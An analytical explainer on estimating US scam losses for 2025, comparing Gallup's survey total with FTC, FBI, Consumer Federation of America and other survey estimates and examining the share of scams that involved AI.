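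The result is higher with 2025 losses. If losses of $10,000 or more again made up 93% of the FTC's total, they came to about $14.8 billion. At a reporting rate of 20%, national losses in this group alone would be $74 billion, more than Gallup's estimate for losses of every size.

In 2025, 6,769 people aged 60 and over reported to the FTC that they had lost $100,000 or more, for a total of about $2.1 billion, according to Inland News Today. If 20% of such victims report their losses, there would be about 34,000 of them in the country, with losses of $10.5 billion. A sample the size of Gallup's would include 0.6 of them on average. More than half of such samples would include none, and would miss the whole $10.5 billion.

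The group is probably larger than that, because only 46% of the fraud reports for 2025 gave an age and the FTC leaves IC3 data out of these figures. HousingWire reports that more than 12,400 people aged 60 and over reported losses above $100,000 to IC3 in 2025. The two counts add up to about 19,000 people, ignoring any overlap. If only 20% of victims report, about one survey sample in five would still include no one from the group. This age group alone could therefore make the survey's total too low by $10 billion or more, or much too high if two or three of its members took part.

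### Other routes into Consumer Sentinel

The comparison also assumes that the scams in Sentinel are the same ones that victims reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Gallup says in its endnotes that its 13% excludes reports to the state agencies and Better Business Bureaus that share data with Sentinel. A victim who told only a state attorney general would count as not having reported to a federal body, even if the $15.9 billion includes their loss. The data sources that the FTC added in 2025 may have made such cases more common.

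These routes raise the amount that should have reached Sentinel above $13.6 billion, which would move it closer to the actual total or past it. A smaller effect lowers the amount, because in about 3% of household scams the victim told federal law enforcement but not the FTC, and IC3 passes on only some of its complaints.

The two totals also cover different losses. Sentinel can include a teenager's loss or a victim's second scam of the year, both of which Gallup left out. It also includes some Canadian reports and duplicates. Gallup attributes part of the gap to differences between the types of scams people report to the FTC and the types they describe in a survey.

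The survey and the FTC data could differ on investment scams, which account for about half of the money in Sentinel. In Gallup's survey, 19% of household scams involved an investment opportunity, but that is a share of scams, not dollars. If the survey found less money lost to investment scams and more to other scams than the FTC did, those differences could offset each other and make the totals agree.

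Gallup could check the reporting answers directly by putting its questions to a random sample of people who reported a loss to the FTC in 2025, much as researchers did with crime victims in the reverse record checks of the 1970s. This would show how many of them mention the scam, give the same loss they reported, and remember telling the FTC. Surveying a second group, whose reports to their bank never reached the FTC, would show how many people wrongly say they told the agency.

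## National estimates made by scaling up complaints

If someone knew what share of scam losses people report, complaints alone would be enough to estimate the national total:

**total loss = reported losses / reporting rate**

If people reported $10 billion in losses and this was a quarter of what they lost, the total was $40 billion. Errors in the reporting rate matter most when the rate is low. Lowering it from 50% to 45% raises the estimated total by a ninth, while lowering it from 10% to 5% doubles the total. Most of the rates used in published estimates are below 15%.

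### The FTC's two totals for 2024

In its December 2025 report on older consumers, the FTC made two estimates of what Americans of all ages lost to fraud in 2024. Both start from the losses in Consumer Sentinel, including the complaints that IC3 shared. For the high estimate, the FTC assumed that people had reported 2.0% of the money lost in frauds under $1,000 and 6.7% of the money lost in larger ones:

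**$154 million / 0.02 + $12.6 billion / 0.067 = about $196 billion**

For the low estimate, it treated losses of $10,000 or more separately and assumed that victims had reported every one of them:

**$154 million / 0.02 + $791 million / 0.067 + $11.8 billion / 1 = $31.3 billion**

Both estimates include $19.5 billion for losses under $10,000. The sixfold difference between them comes entirely from a single assumption about larger losses. Both start with the same $11.8 billion in complaints about those losses, which the low estimate counts once and the high estimate multiplies by about 15.

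The table shows what other assumptions would give. The last column applies the same method to the $15.9 billion reported for 2025, as if small and large losses had made up the same shares as in 2024:

| Share of losses of $10,000 or more that people report | Total for 2024 | Total for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | $196 billion | $244 billion |
| 10% | $138 billion | $172 billion |
| 20% | $79 billion | $98 billion |
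| 30% | $59 billion | $73 billion |
| 50% | $43 billion | $54 billion |
| 100% | $31 billion | $39 billion |

To reach Gallup's $68 billion for 2025 with this method, people would have to report about a third of the money in large losses.

The FTC's low estimate of $31.3 billion isn't a strict minimum, even though the FTC calls it "very conservative" and it's hard to imagine that everyone who loses $10,000 files a report. Of that total, $19.5 billion depends on the reporting rates for smaller losses, and Gallup's results suggest the 2% rate may be too low. If the losses of personal victims followed the quartiles for household scams, scams under $1,000 cost them at most $6.3 billion in 2025. The FTC's method gives $7.7 billion for 2024, when people reported less fraud than in 2025. This is weak evidence, because the FTC's fraud category is broader than Gallup's definition and Gallup left out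 second scams.

The true total would exceed the high estimate of $195.9 billion if victims reported less than 6.7% of the dollars in large losses. The FTC nevertheless told Congress in March 2026 that the cost of fraud in 2024 could have been "as high as $195.9 billion", and The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* repeats the figure. Readers who see only that figure can't tell that the FTC also arrived at an estimate of $31.3 billion from the same complaints.

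### Nine FTC cases

The 2.0% and 6.7% come from Raval (2020), *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, a study by an FTC economist. When the agency takes a company to court, it often gets records of the customers affected. Raval checked whether the customers named in nine such cases had complained about the company to the FTC or another organisation that contributes complaints to Sentinel. On average, 2.0% had done so in cases with an average loss under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases with a higher average loss.

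This method is more reliable than asking victims whether they reported, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But according to the FTC's summary, none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, while losses of that size make up 93% of the dollar losses reported in Sentinel. The high estimate therefore applies the 6.7% rate almost entirely to losses larger than the average in any case studied.

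Raval also grouped complaint rates by the average loss in each case, while the FTC applies them to each individual loss. A case with an average loss of $1,500 could include many customers who lost $200. If those customers rarely complained, the complaint rate among people who lost more than $1,000 would be higher than 6.7%, and the national total would be lower.

The choice of cases could bias the estimate in either direction. The FTC finds some of its cases through complaints, so the companies it sues may have attracted more complaints than usual. That would make the measured complaint rates too high and the estimated totals too low. But some customers in FTC cases may never realise they were deceived, which would have the opposite effect. For example, the FTC recently settled charges that a footwear company had made false claims about pain relief, and a buyer whose knees still hurt may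 not suspect deception. Someone who loses $50,000 to a fake trading platform is much more likely to recognise the fraud.

The nine cases also predate 2020. Since then, the FTC has redesigned its reporting website and added dozens of data sources. If a larger share of losses now reaches Sentinel, dividing by the old rates gives totals that are too high.

A more accurate rate for large losses would require the same kind of matching for victims who lost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Investigators sometimes recover lists of victims from investment scams, and even a few such lists would help narrow the sixfold range.

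The FTC cites a second study, Anderson (2021), *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, which analysed several of the agency's surveys. Only 4.8% of fraud victims said they had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. The frauds were mostly small; in the 2017 survey, the median loss was $100, and three-quarters of victims who gave an amount had lost $250 or less.

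The FTC didn't use Anderson's 4.8% in either of its estimates. Dividing all reported losses for 2024 by 4.8% would give about $266 billion, but that would require assuming that someone who loses $100,000 is no more likely to complain than someone who loses $100.

### The FTC's estimate for 2025

On 19 October 2026, the FTC published a new estimate of 2025 losses among people aged 60 and over. Rijo reports a range of $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion, but Novak gives the lower figure as $13.5 billion. Almazora (2026), in *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says*, mentions only the upper figure.

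For 2024, the range for older adults was $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. This range is wider than the one for all adults because large losses are more common among older adults, who accounted for 43% of reported losses of $10,000 or more but 22% of those under $1,000. Many people don't give their age, so the FTC assumed they had the same mix of ages as others who lost similar amounts.

The upper estimate rose by 47% in a year, while losses reported by older adults rose by only 25%. The difference is probably because the 25% figure excludes IC3 complaints, whereas the FTC's estimates for 2024 included those that IC3 shared. IC3's figures show a 61% rise in losses among people over 60.

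If the FTC kept the same method for 2025, the two ends of the range reveal how much money in large losses went into it:

**($119.5 billion − $13.3 billion) / (1 / 0.067 − 1) = $7.6 billion**

The corresponding amount for 2024 was about $5.1 billion. Every additional dollar reported adds about $15 to the upper estimate, so an extra $2.5 billion in complaints explains nearly all of its $38 billion rise. The upper estimate is a poor measure of how fast fraud is growing, because it would rise just as much if older adults lost no more than before and only became more willing to complain.

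### The Consumer Federation of America's multiplier

The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, uses a single rate for all losses. The July 2026 update of the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) starts from the FBI's total for 2025:

**$20.877 billion × 7.1 = $148.2 billion**

The multiplier of 7.1 comes from a 2017 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey in which about 14% of financial fraud victims had reported the fraud to law enforcement (1 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 7.1).

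The FBI total includes losses that have little to do with scams against individuals. The Federation also publishes an estimate of $125.6 billion, which scales up only the losses from cyber-enabled fraud. That estimate still includes business email compromise, whose losses rise from $3.0 billion to $21.6 billion when scaled up. The 14% reporting rate is for individuals, and there is no obvious reason why a company that has wired $500,000 to a criminal would report it equally rarely. Scaling up only the FBI crime types closest to Gallup's definition, which account for $14.0 billion in losses, would give about $99 billion.

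Some of the money probably wasn't lost by Americans. The Federation's table of the 50 states and Washington, D.C. adds up to $134.0 billion, or $1,009 per household. The other $14.2 billion of the $148.2 billion total comes from about 93,000 complaints that aren't in the table, presumably from US territories, other countries and people who gave no state.

The Federation calls a multiplier of 7.1 "the conservative choice" because some studies have found that only 4% to 5% of cases are reported. Those rates would mean multiplying the FBI total by 20 to 25, which would give $418 billion to $522 billion. The top of that range is above $500 billion, like the estimates Fortune mentioned, though those may have a different basis.

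Using a reporting rate of 14% instead of 5% lowers the estimate but doesn't necessarily make it too low. Anderson's 4.8% rate comes mainly from people who lost a few hundred dollars at most, whereas the average loss per IC3 complaint is $20,699.

A better reason to think 7.1 could be too small is that people who tell the local police don't necessarily tell IC3. Gallup's respondents reported more household scams to state or local law enforcement than to federal authorities. If only half of the people who told law enforcement filed a complaint with IC3, the multiplier would be about 14. But this calculation still treats a share of victims as a share of dollars, which makes the estimate too large.

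### Shares of victims and shares of dollars

The 14% counts every victim equally, whether they lost $50 or $500,000. Scaling up a dollar total requires the share of all lost money that people reported. The two rates are equal only if the victims who report lost the same amount on average as all victims.

Suppose that 100 people fall for scams, and that those who lose more are more likely to report:

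| | Smaller losses | Larger losses | All victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Loss per victim | $500 | $20,000 | $2,450 on average |
| Share who report | 10% | 50% | 14% |
| Total losses | $45,000 | $200,000 | $245,000 |
| Reported losses | $4,500 | $100,000 | $104,500 |

Here, 14% of victims report, but they account for 43% of the money lost. Dividing the reported $104,500 by 43% gives the correct total of $245,000, while dividing it by 14% gives $746,000, about three times as much.

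The relationship between the two rates is:

**share of dollars reported = share of victims who report × (mean loss of those who report / mean loss of all victims)**

Using the victim-weighted rate means assuming that victims who didn't complain lost as much on average as those who did. For the Federation's estimate, this implies about 7.2 million incidents with an average loss of $20,699. That is nearly five times the mean loss among Gallup's personal victims, and many of the FBI's complaints involve no loss.

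The size of the error depends on how strongly reporting rises with the loss. In Raval's data, the reporting rate was more than three times as high in cases with larger average losses, and Gallup also found that victims reported expensive scams more often. Neither source provides much information about the largest losses. Fortune's article describes a man who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings and was too ashamed to tell most of his family. If such shame keeps many of the people with the largest losses from reporting, the dollar-weighted reporting rate could be lower than the pattern among smaller losses suggests.

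The FTC avoids part of this problem by using separate rates for small and large losses. But its high estimate uses the same 6.7% rate for every loss from $1,000 to several million dollars. Most of the money is near the top of that range, where the rate is least certain.

### Applying Gallup's reporting rates

Gallup's respondents put the federal reporting rate at 13% for all household scams and 20% for those costing $2,000 or more. Dividing the FTC's total for 2025 by each rate gives:

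**$15.9 billion / 0.13 = $122 billion**

**$15.9 billion / 0.20 = $80 billion**

The 13% rate is victim-weighted, so the first result has the same flaw as the Federation's. That first result is 80% higher than the survey's direct estimate of $68 billion and above the upper end of Gallup's confidence interval. The 20% rate is closer to a dollar-weighted rate, and the result based on it is only about 17% above the direct estimate.

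Gallup's rates are still much higher than Raval's. Gallup's respondents may have overstated how often victims reported, as the comparison with IC3's complaints also suggests. Matching may have missed some real complaints, for example when a relative filed them or a name was misspelled. The two studies also covered different kinds of fraud, so both sets of rates could be roughly right for their own cases.

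If Raval's rates applied to the losses Gallup measured, the national total would be well above $200 billion, about twice the upper end of the survey's interval. Gallup's sample could have missed some very large losses, but a gap that wide suggests people report more than 6.7% of large losses.

### No official national estimate

The FTC's range is the closest thing to an official US estimate, but it covers fraud in general, and the agency made it on its own. Bagdoyan (2026), a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), told Congress in *Consumer Protection* that the government has no single estimate of the number of scams or the money lost to them. The GAO audits federal agencies for Congress.

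GAO identified 13 federal agencies that work against scams. Eight of them receive complaints from the public, but only three publish annual summaries: the FBI, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The form used by the FBI's IC3 has no field for marking a complaint as a scam, so analysts infer the type of crime from the written description. At GAO's request, the FBI estimated that it had received about 589,000 scam complaints in 2023, with $10.55 billion in losses. The CFPB couldn't give a comparable dollar amount because it doesn't require people to state their losses.

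In April 2025, GAO recommended that the three agencies jointly produce one government-wide estimate of the number of consumers affected by scams and how much money they lose, including unreported scams. It also asked them to agree on a definition of a scam. In 2023, the Federal Reserve had defined a scam as the use of deception or manipulation intended to achieve financial gain. This is broader than Gallup's definition because it includes attempts that fail to make money.

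The FBI rejected both recommendations. In October 2025, it told GAO that producing independent estimates would take resources from disrupting criminal networks and protecting the public. It said this wouldn't be a wise use of taxpayers' money. It considered agencies with a statistical or consumer protection role, such as the FTC, better suited to the work, but offered to contribute data and analysis. The FBI also argued that agencies operate under different laws and that it has no power to make others adopt a common definition.

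GAO replied that it had asked the FBI to collaborate on an estimate, not to produce one alone. GAO also argued that knowing the scale of the problem would help the government set priorities and judge whether its spending against fraud is worthwhile. The FBI's point about who should do the work is reasonable, but it supports letting another agency lead, not going without an estimate.

The FTC neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. In November 2025, it pointed out that it already publishes estimates, including the $158.3 billion in fraud losses for 2023 that Stop Scams Alliance had cited. GAO describes that figure as the upper end of the FTC's estimate. GAO responded that one agency's estimate of all consumer fraud isn't a government-wide estimate of scam losses. The FTC also objected to the Federal Reserve's definition because it doesn't match the conduct the FTC is responsible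 for policing. FTC officials had earlier told GAO that deriving a single accurate estimate from complaints would take more research.

The CFPB said it would watch what the FBI and FTC did before deciding whether to act. When Bagdoyan testified in March 2026, the three agencies had described some plans to improve their data, such as aligning their scam categories, but none had said whether the work was under way or when it would start. GAO continued to call for a single estimate.

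## What other US surveys have found

The government has no single estimate of scam losses, but three federal bodies and several private organisations have run surveys. The share of adults who were victims within one year ranges from 1.25% in one survey to 70% in another. Gallup's 5.8% is near the low end.

*Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021) describes the largest of these surveys, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' Supplemental Fraud Survey. About 51,200 adults answered it in late 2017, in person or by phone, at the end of an interview about other crimes. The same year, the FTC hired Gallup to do the interviews for its fourth telephone survey of consumer fraud. In its plan for that survey, the FTC (2017) rejected an internet panel, partly because many older and poorer adults weren't online. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026)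 draws on an online survey from October 2025.

Among the private surveys, AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll, and AARP surveyed 1,423 adults in 2025. Bera (2025), in *A Pervasive Threat*, a report for the Aspen Institute, analyses the University of Southern California's Understanding America Study. JPMorganChase, a funder of Gallup's survey, also supported that report, and Stop Scams Alliance was a partner on it. Georgia CEO's *Scams Total $64B in Losses and Impact 7 in 10 Americans* (2025) carries the announcement of a survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and Iris, which sells identity protection.

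Every share in the table refers to the respondent personally:

| Survey | What counts | Period | Respondents | Share of adults | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2026 | Deceived into losing money | 2025 | 5,173 from a probability-based panel | 5.8% | $68 billion before refunds |
| Gallup, 2023 | Tricked into sending money or giving account access | One year | Phone poll | About 8% | No total |
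| Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2017 | Seven types of fraud, money not fully returned | 12 months | 51,200 from randomly chosen households | 1.25% | $3.2 billion |
| FTC, 2017 | A long list of frauds, including unauthorised billing | One year | About 3,700 planned, by phone | 15.9% | Median of $100 |
| Federal Reserve, 2025 | Fraud or scams not involving a credit card | 12 months | Online survey | 8% (5% lost money) | $100 billion before refunds, $56 billion after |
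| Understanding America Study, 2024–25 | Money taken, or an attempt to take it | 12 months | 3,812, weighted to represent US adults | 33% | $42.7 billion after refunds |
| Global Anti-Scam Alliance, 2025 | "Scammed", with or without a loss | 12 months | Not given in the announcement | 70% (about 22% lost money) | $64 billion |
| AP-NORC, 2026 | Scammed into giving away money | No period given | 1,133 from a probability-based panel | 17% | No total |
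| AARP, 2025 | Money stolen or sensitive information misused | Ever | 1,423 adults | 41% | No total |

The drop from about 8% in Gallup's 2023 poll to 5.8% doesn't show that scams became rarer. If that poll had about 1,000 respondents, as national phone polls often do, sampling error could explain most of the difference. The 2023 figure may also include people who lost no money.

### Lifetime totals, stolen information and attempts

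Gallup's 2026 survey shows how much the period matters, since 24% of adults had lost money to a scammer at some point in their adult lives. AP-NORC reports its 17% without a period, so it should be compared with Gallup's 24%, not its 6%. Bera cites another such figure from Pew Research Center (2025), which found that about one in five adults had lost money to an online scam or attack.

These lifetime shares are fairly close, although the gap between 17% and 24% is too large for sampling error. The questions' wording may explain it. Someone who paid a fake web shop has lost money but may not think of it as "giving away" money. Gallup also asked about "any time in your adult life", which may have led people to think further back.

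The share of victims is much higher when stolen information is counted. In the AP-NORC poll, 24% of adults had given personal information to a scammer, and Claims Journal reports that about three in ten had lost either money or information. The article also cites Gallup's figure of one in ten, which covers household scams in a single year.

AARP's figure of 41% includes people whose information was misused by criminals, although the headline of its article on the survey is "4 in 10 Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud". Gallup asked about identity theft separately and found that 25% of adults had experienced it, compared with 24% for scams. If the two were independent, 43% of adults would have experienced at least one, so AARP's figure is compatible with Gallup's.

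Counting attempted fraud can raise the share of people classed as victims even more. Langton, Krebs and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Quality of the National Crime Victimization Survey Supplemental Fraud Survey*, compared the Bureau of Justice Statistics' results with 14 other sources. In one of these, a 2013 AARP survey, 2% of respondents had lost money to fraud. Including people who responded to a fraudulent offer without losing anything raised the share to 6.8%, and including everyone who had received such an offer raised it to 67%.

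The Understanding America Study asked about situations in which someone "takes or tries to take your money, without your permission or through deception". This includes stolen card numbers and failed attempts. Bera gives an average loss of nearly $2,400 and total unrefunded losses of $42.7 billion. If the average covers only people who were left with a loss, there were about 18 million of them, or 7% of adults, compared with the 33% in the report's main finding.

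CBN's *Are You About to Get Scammed?* reports that 73% of adults in the Pew survey had fallen victim to some kind of online scam or attack. The most common kind was a fraudulent charge on a credit or debit card, which Gallup's definition generally excludes.

The Federal Reserve's figures show the same effect within a single year. Twenty percent of adults reported some kind of financial fraud, but only 8% reported fraud that didn't involve a credit card. About two-thirds of that 8% lost money, which comes to 5.2% of adults, or 13.9 million people. That is close to Gallup's 15.5 million.

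The Federal Reserve's question also covers thefts without deception, so its estimate matches Gallup's less closely than it appears to. A debit card was involved in 41% of the cases. If all of these were thefts without deception and led to losses as often as the other cases, about 8 million people would have lost money in the remaining cases. Some debit card cases were surely scams, so the comparable number is probably between 8 and 14 million.

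### Lists of scams and general questions

Gallup conducted both the FTC's 2017 survey, in which 15.9% of adults were victims, and its own 2026 survey, in which 5.8% were. The FTC asked about each kind of fraud separately. For example, it asked whether respondents had paid someone who promised to remove true but negative information from their credit record. In 2026, Gallup instead asked one general question about being deceived by a scammer. A specific description can remind people of a small payment they wouldn't otherwise recall.

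The FTC's earlier results suggest how much the list matters. In 2011, its survey found 25.6 million victims, or 10.8% of adults. For 2017, the FTC added four frauds to the list. According to the FTC, three of these were among the most common: fraudulent computer repairs, false claims that people owed the government money, and unauthorised charges for mobile phone items. Each had more than 2 million victims. If nobody fell for more than one, and none of these victims would have counted under the old list, they explain at least 40% of the increase of about 14 million victims. But a longer list also widens the definition of fraud, so this doesn't show how much of the increase came from better recall.

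Lists can also pick up experiences that aren't scams. The FTC counted people as victims if they had paid for a business opportunity and earned less than half of what they had been led to expect. Langton and colleagues point out that some of them may not have worked hard enough. The Bureau of Justice Statistics counted this type of fraud only if someone had tricked or lied to the respondent.

Surveys that ask about only one type of fraud can still find high rates. Two such surveys had the highest shares in the comparison by Langton and colleagues, with 21% for tech support scams in a Microsoft survey and 18.3% for investment fraud in an AARP survey of investors. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found investment fraud among only about 0.01% of all adults.

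The Bureau of Justice Statistics had expected about 12% of respondents to be fraud victims, but found 1.25%. Its definition of a victim explains little of the shortfall, because even the broadest of the five definitions Morgan reports, which includes anyone who answered yes to any of the opening questions, gives only 1.60%. The narrowest, limited to those who had also tried to get their money back and saw no chance of success, gives 0.78%.

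Growth in fraud since 2017 doesn't fully explain the gap with Gallup either. Langton and colleagues counted 1.14 million comparable reports in Consumer Sentinel for 2017, and the FTC received 3 million fraud reports in 2025. If the number of victims had grown at the same rate, the 2017 figure of 1.25% would have risen to 3.3%, still well below Gallup's 5.8%. Even 3.3% is probably too high, because the database has gained many new sources of reports.

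The remaining difference could come from how the Bureau of Justice Statistics asked its questions. It first asked about broad categories, such as any product or service that never arrived or turned out to be a scam, and only then asked for details. Respondents had also just finished a long interview about crime, so they may have been tired or may not have thought of a fake web shop as a crime. The crime setting alone can't explain much, because it lowered reported fraud only modestly in Beals's experiment.

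Complaint counts don't settle which survey is closer to the truth. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' results imply that 58,000 victims complained to IC3 in 2017, but IC3 received about 231,000 comparable complaints, including some about failed attempts. This suggests the survey missed many victims. Yet the same results imply that 169,000 people told a Better Business Bureau, whose scam database recorded only 31,000 reports. Some may have complained through another channel, and others may have confused the organisation with a different one.

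Langton and colleagues conclude that existing data can't show whether the Bureau of Justice Statistics avoided false reports or missed real victims. They recommend randomly assigning half of a probability-based panel to answer general questions and the other half to answer a detailed list. That would measure the effect of the questions without any difference in who takes part.

### Volunteers and random samples

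Surveys of volunteer panels can overestimate rare events because even a few careless respondents add many false victims. If 6% of people are victims and 4% of respondents answer at random, a single yes-or-no question raises the measured share to nearly 8%, because half of the careless respondents say yes. A list of seven questions raises it to nearly 10%, because almost all of the careless respondents say yes at least once. A detailed list is therefore more likely to overestimate the number of victims in a panel with many careless members.

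The tests by Pew and Raynes suggest that volunteer panels do have more of them, but the evidence on fraud in particular is weaker.

The best comparison is between the 2016 test on an opt-in panel and the Bureau of Justice Statistics' survey. DeLiema and Mottola, who ran the test, also helped develop the government survey, and both covered seven types of fraud. Even the lower of the two shares from the opt-in panel, 19.8%, was about 16 times the share in the government survey. The gap was wider for people reporting several types of fraud, with 14.6% of the opt-in panel reporting at least four types and about 0.06% of adults in the government survey reporting two or more.

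Real experiences are unlikely to have differed that much. But the questions, the interviewers and the crime setting also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to recruitment alone.

The Bureau of Justice Statistics also tested draft questions about fraud on about 300 volunteers from an online panel and 40 people interviewed in person. Many answered yes because of experiences that weren't fraud, such as a legitimate investment that lost money or fast food that looked worse than its picture. The researchers reworded the questions between rounds until such answers became less common. This is good evidence that a question's wording can lead a survey to count people as victims when they weren't defrauded, but Langton and colleagues don't compare the two groups' error rates.

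Random recruitment doesn't guarantee an accurate result either. The FTC's 2011 phone survey had a response rate of about 15%, and about 17,000 households never answered the phone. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' survey had a combined response rate of 57.6%, far higher than that of a typical panel survey. Its sample was probably the best of any survey in the table, but a good sample can't correct for questions that don't remind respondents of scams they experienced.

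### Two totals near $65 billion

The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's $64 billion is only $4 billion below Gallup's total. To see whether the two surveys support each other, it helps to split each total into the number of people who lost money and their mean loss:

| Survey | People who lost money | Mean loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2026 | 15.5 million | $4,371 | $68 billion |
| Global Anti-Scam Alliance, 2025 | 59 million | $1,087 | $64 billion |
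| Federal Reserve, 2025 | 13.9 million | $7,200 | $100 billion |
| Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2017 | 3.0 million | $1,090 | $3.2 billion |

The 59 million figure is the Alliance's total losses divided by its mean loss. It equals 22% of all adults, although the announcement in Georgia CEO says that more than 20% "of those affected" lost money. If that meant 20% of the 70% who were scammed, only 14% of adults would have lost money, and the total would be about $41 billion. The 20% most likely refers to everyone in the survey.

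The Alliance found nearly four times as many victims as Gallup, but a mean loss a quarter as large. Multiplying Gallup's number of victims by the Alliance's mean loss gives total losses of $17 billion, while multiplying the Alliance's number by Gallup's mean gives $257 billion. The Alliance's figure for the share of people who lost money in one year is also almost as high as Gallup's figure for a lifetime, 24%. Both shares could be right only if nearly the same people lost money every year.

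The totals could still support each other if both surveys measured the same large losses, which make up most of the money, and Gallup missed about 43 million people who lost very little, perhaps $100 each. The FTC's 2017 survey makes this more plausible, since it found 40 million victims with a median loss of $100. But Gallup is unlikely to have missed almost three-quarters of all victims, because a quarter of the household scams in its survey cost $125 or less, which shows it could find small losses.

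Even if both surveys were measuring the same total, their estimates would be this close mostly by luck. Gallup's interval implies a standard error of about $21 billion, so if the Alliance's figure were exactly right, Gallup's estimate would fall within $4 billion of it only about 15% of the time. The similarity is therefore very little additional evidence for the $68 billion estimate.

The Bureau of Justice Statistics' $3.2 billion is too low to compare directly, because its survey found few victims and because it capped the largest losses to protect respondents' identities. Morgan says the cap means the true total is higher. In the same survey, victims who told the police lost $3,440 on average, compared with $700 for the others, so the 14% of victims who reported had lost 45% of the money. If the Consumer Federation of America based its multiplier on the share of money lost rather than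 the share of victims, the multiplier would fall from 7.1 to about 2.2, and its estimate would fall from $148 billion to about $47 billion.

The Federal Reserve's survey is a better check on Gallup's. It found a similar number of people who lost money, and the sizes of their losses are also similar:

| Loss before refunds | Gallup, household scams | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | $125 | $150 |
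| Median | $500 | $500 |
| Upper quartile | $2,000 | $1,800 |

The agreement supports the estimates of typical losses, though the Federal Reserve asked about each person's most recent fraud and Gallup asked about the household's most costly scam. It is much weaker evidence about the total, which depends mostly on the largest losses. In the Federal Reserve's data, one victim in ten lost $9,000 or more. Given a mean loss of about $7,200 across all victims, that tenth must account for at least 70% of the money. Gallup's interval of $33 billion to $114 billion includes the $100 billion total, but it also includes totals half or a third as large.

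One respondent told the Federal Reserve that they had lost $5 million. The Federal Reserve left this answer out of its tables on the size of losses, but didn't specify in its note on the exclusion whether it also left the answer out of the $100 billion total. The answer alone would exceed that total if the respondent represented more than 20,000 adults. In a survey the size of Gallup's, the same answer would have added about $260 billion to the estimated losses.

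Total losses after refunds in the Federal Reserve's survey fell from $63 billion in 2024 (Federal Reserve, 2025) to $56 billion in 2025, while losses reported to the FTC rose by about a quarter. The survey total may have fallen because the later sample happened to include fewer people with very large losses.

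## How much of the total involved AI

Gallup asked respondents whether the scam in their household had included any of several features. Twelve percent said it had included AI or a deepfake (a fake video, image or voice made with AI), the least common of the features named in the text of Gallup's report. The most common was a website that collected financial or personal details (40%), followed by advance fees (24%), investment opportunities (19%), money the victim supposedly owed (17%) and computer problems (17%).

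The 12% comes from 472 respondents, so only about 57 people reported AI. Gallup's margin of error of 5.2 points for this group applies to answers near 50%. For an answer of 12%, the margin is:

**5.2 × √(0.12 × 0.88) / 0.5 = 3.4 percentage points**

Sampling error alone therefore allows anything from 8.6% to 15.4%.

### What victims could notice

Respondents judged whether a scammer had used AI, which Gallup warns in an endnote may be hard to evaluate or detect. Roughly 200 of the 472 were describing a scam against someone else in their home, not their own experience.

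A victim can easily miss the use of AI, especially in writing. Text messages and emails each played a part in 45% of household scams, and a chatbot's message can look just like a person's. One woman told Gallup about a fake job interview held entirely through written messages on Microsoft Teams. She had no voice or face to go by, so she could hardly have known whether a person or a chatbot was asking the questions.

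People can also blame AI for ordinary deception. Another woman lost money to a caller posing as a veterinary clinic and said the scammers "had the perfect answer" to every question. Either software or an experienced con artist with a script could have supplied those answers. Victims may also find it less embarrassing to have been fooled by advanced technology than by a person.

The formula for correcting the victim count works here too. The table shows the true share of scams that included AI, given a reported share of 12%:

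| Victims of scams without AI who wrongly report it | Victims notice all AI | They notice half | They notice a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 24% | 48% |
| 5% | 7% | 16% | 35% |
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 13% |

The answer also depends on what "included AI" means. If it covers any use, such as a chatbot correcting the grammar of an email, victims probably missed most cases and 12% is too low. If it means a cloned voice or a fake video, 12% could well be too high. Someone who bought a worthless "AI trading program" could also have answered yes, even if the scammers used no AI.

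### Why the answer isn't $8 billion

Losses to AI-enabled scams can't be reliably estimated by taking 12% of the $68 billion, which would give $8.2 billion. The 12% is a share of scams, not of money lost. It also covers all household scams, while the $68 billion covers only personal victims.

If 12% of the roughly 270 personal victims reported that AI was involved, that would be about 32 people. If each of them had lost $500, the median for household scams, the national total for AI scams would be $0.9 billion. If one of them had lost $200,000 instead, the total would be more than $12 billion.

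Gallup could add up the losses that these respondents reported, but the result would be very imprecise. If scams with and without AI had the same spread of losses, the standard error would be about $8 billion, as large as the estimate.

The same shortcut gives impossible results for the other features. A scam can have several of them, so the six shares above add up to 129%. Multiplying $68 billion by each share and adding the results gives $88 billion, more than the total.

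To estimate how much money people lost because of AI, researchers would need to know how many AI-assisted scams would have failed without it. Even a perfect record of which scams involved AI wouldn't show this. For example, a scammer who used a chatbot to translate a message might have got the same payment with a human translator.

### The FBI's AI category

The FBI's report for 2025 was the first in the nearly 25-year history of its complaint center, IC3, to include a section on AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The FBI report lists 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, an average of about $40,000 each. These made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses in the report.

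"AI Related" is a descriptor, a tag the center uses for tracking in addition to a complaint's crime type. The FBI defines it to mean that the reported information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Analysts apply descriptors when they review complaints. The definition doesn't require proof that the criminal used AI, so a complaint about a fake AI trading program would qualify. If a victim believed a cloned voice was real and never mentioned AI, the complaint would not qualify.

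The average loss is nearly twice the $20,699 for all complaints, mostly because investment fraud makes up a larger share of the AI complaints:

| Complaints in 2025 | Number | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million | $145,000 |
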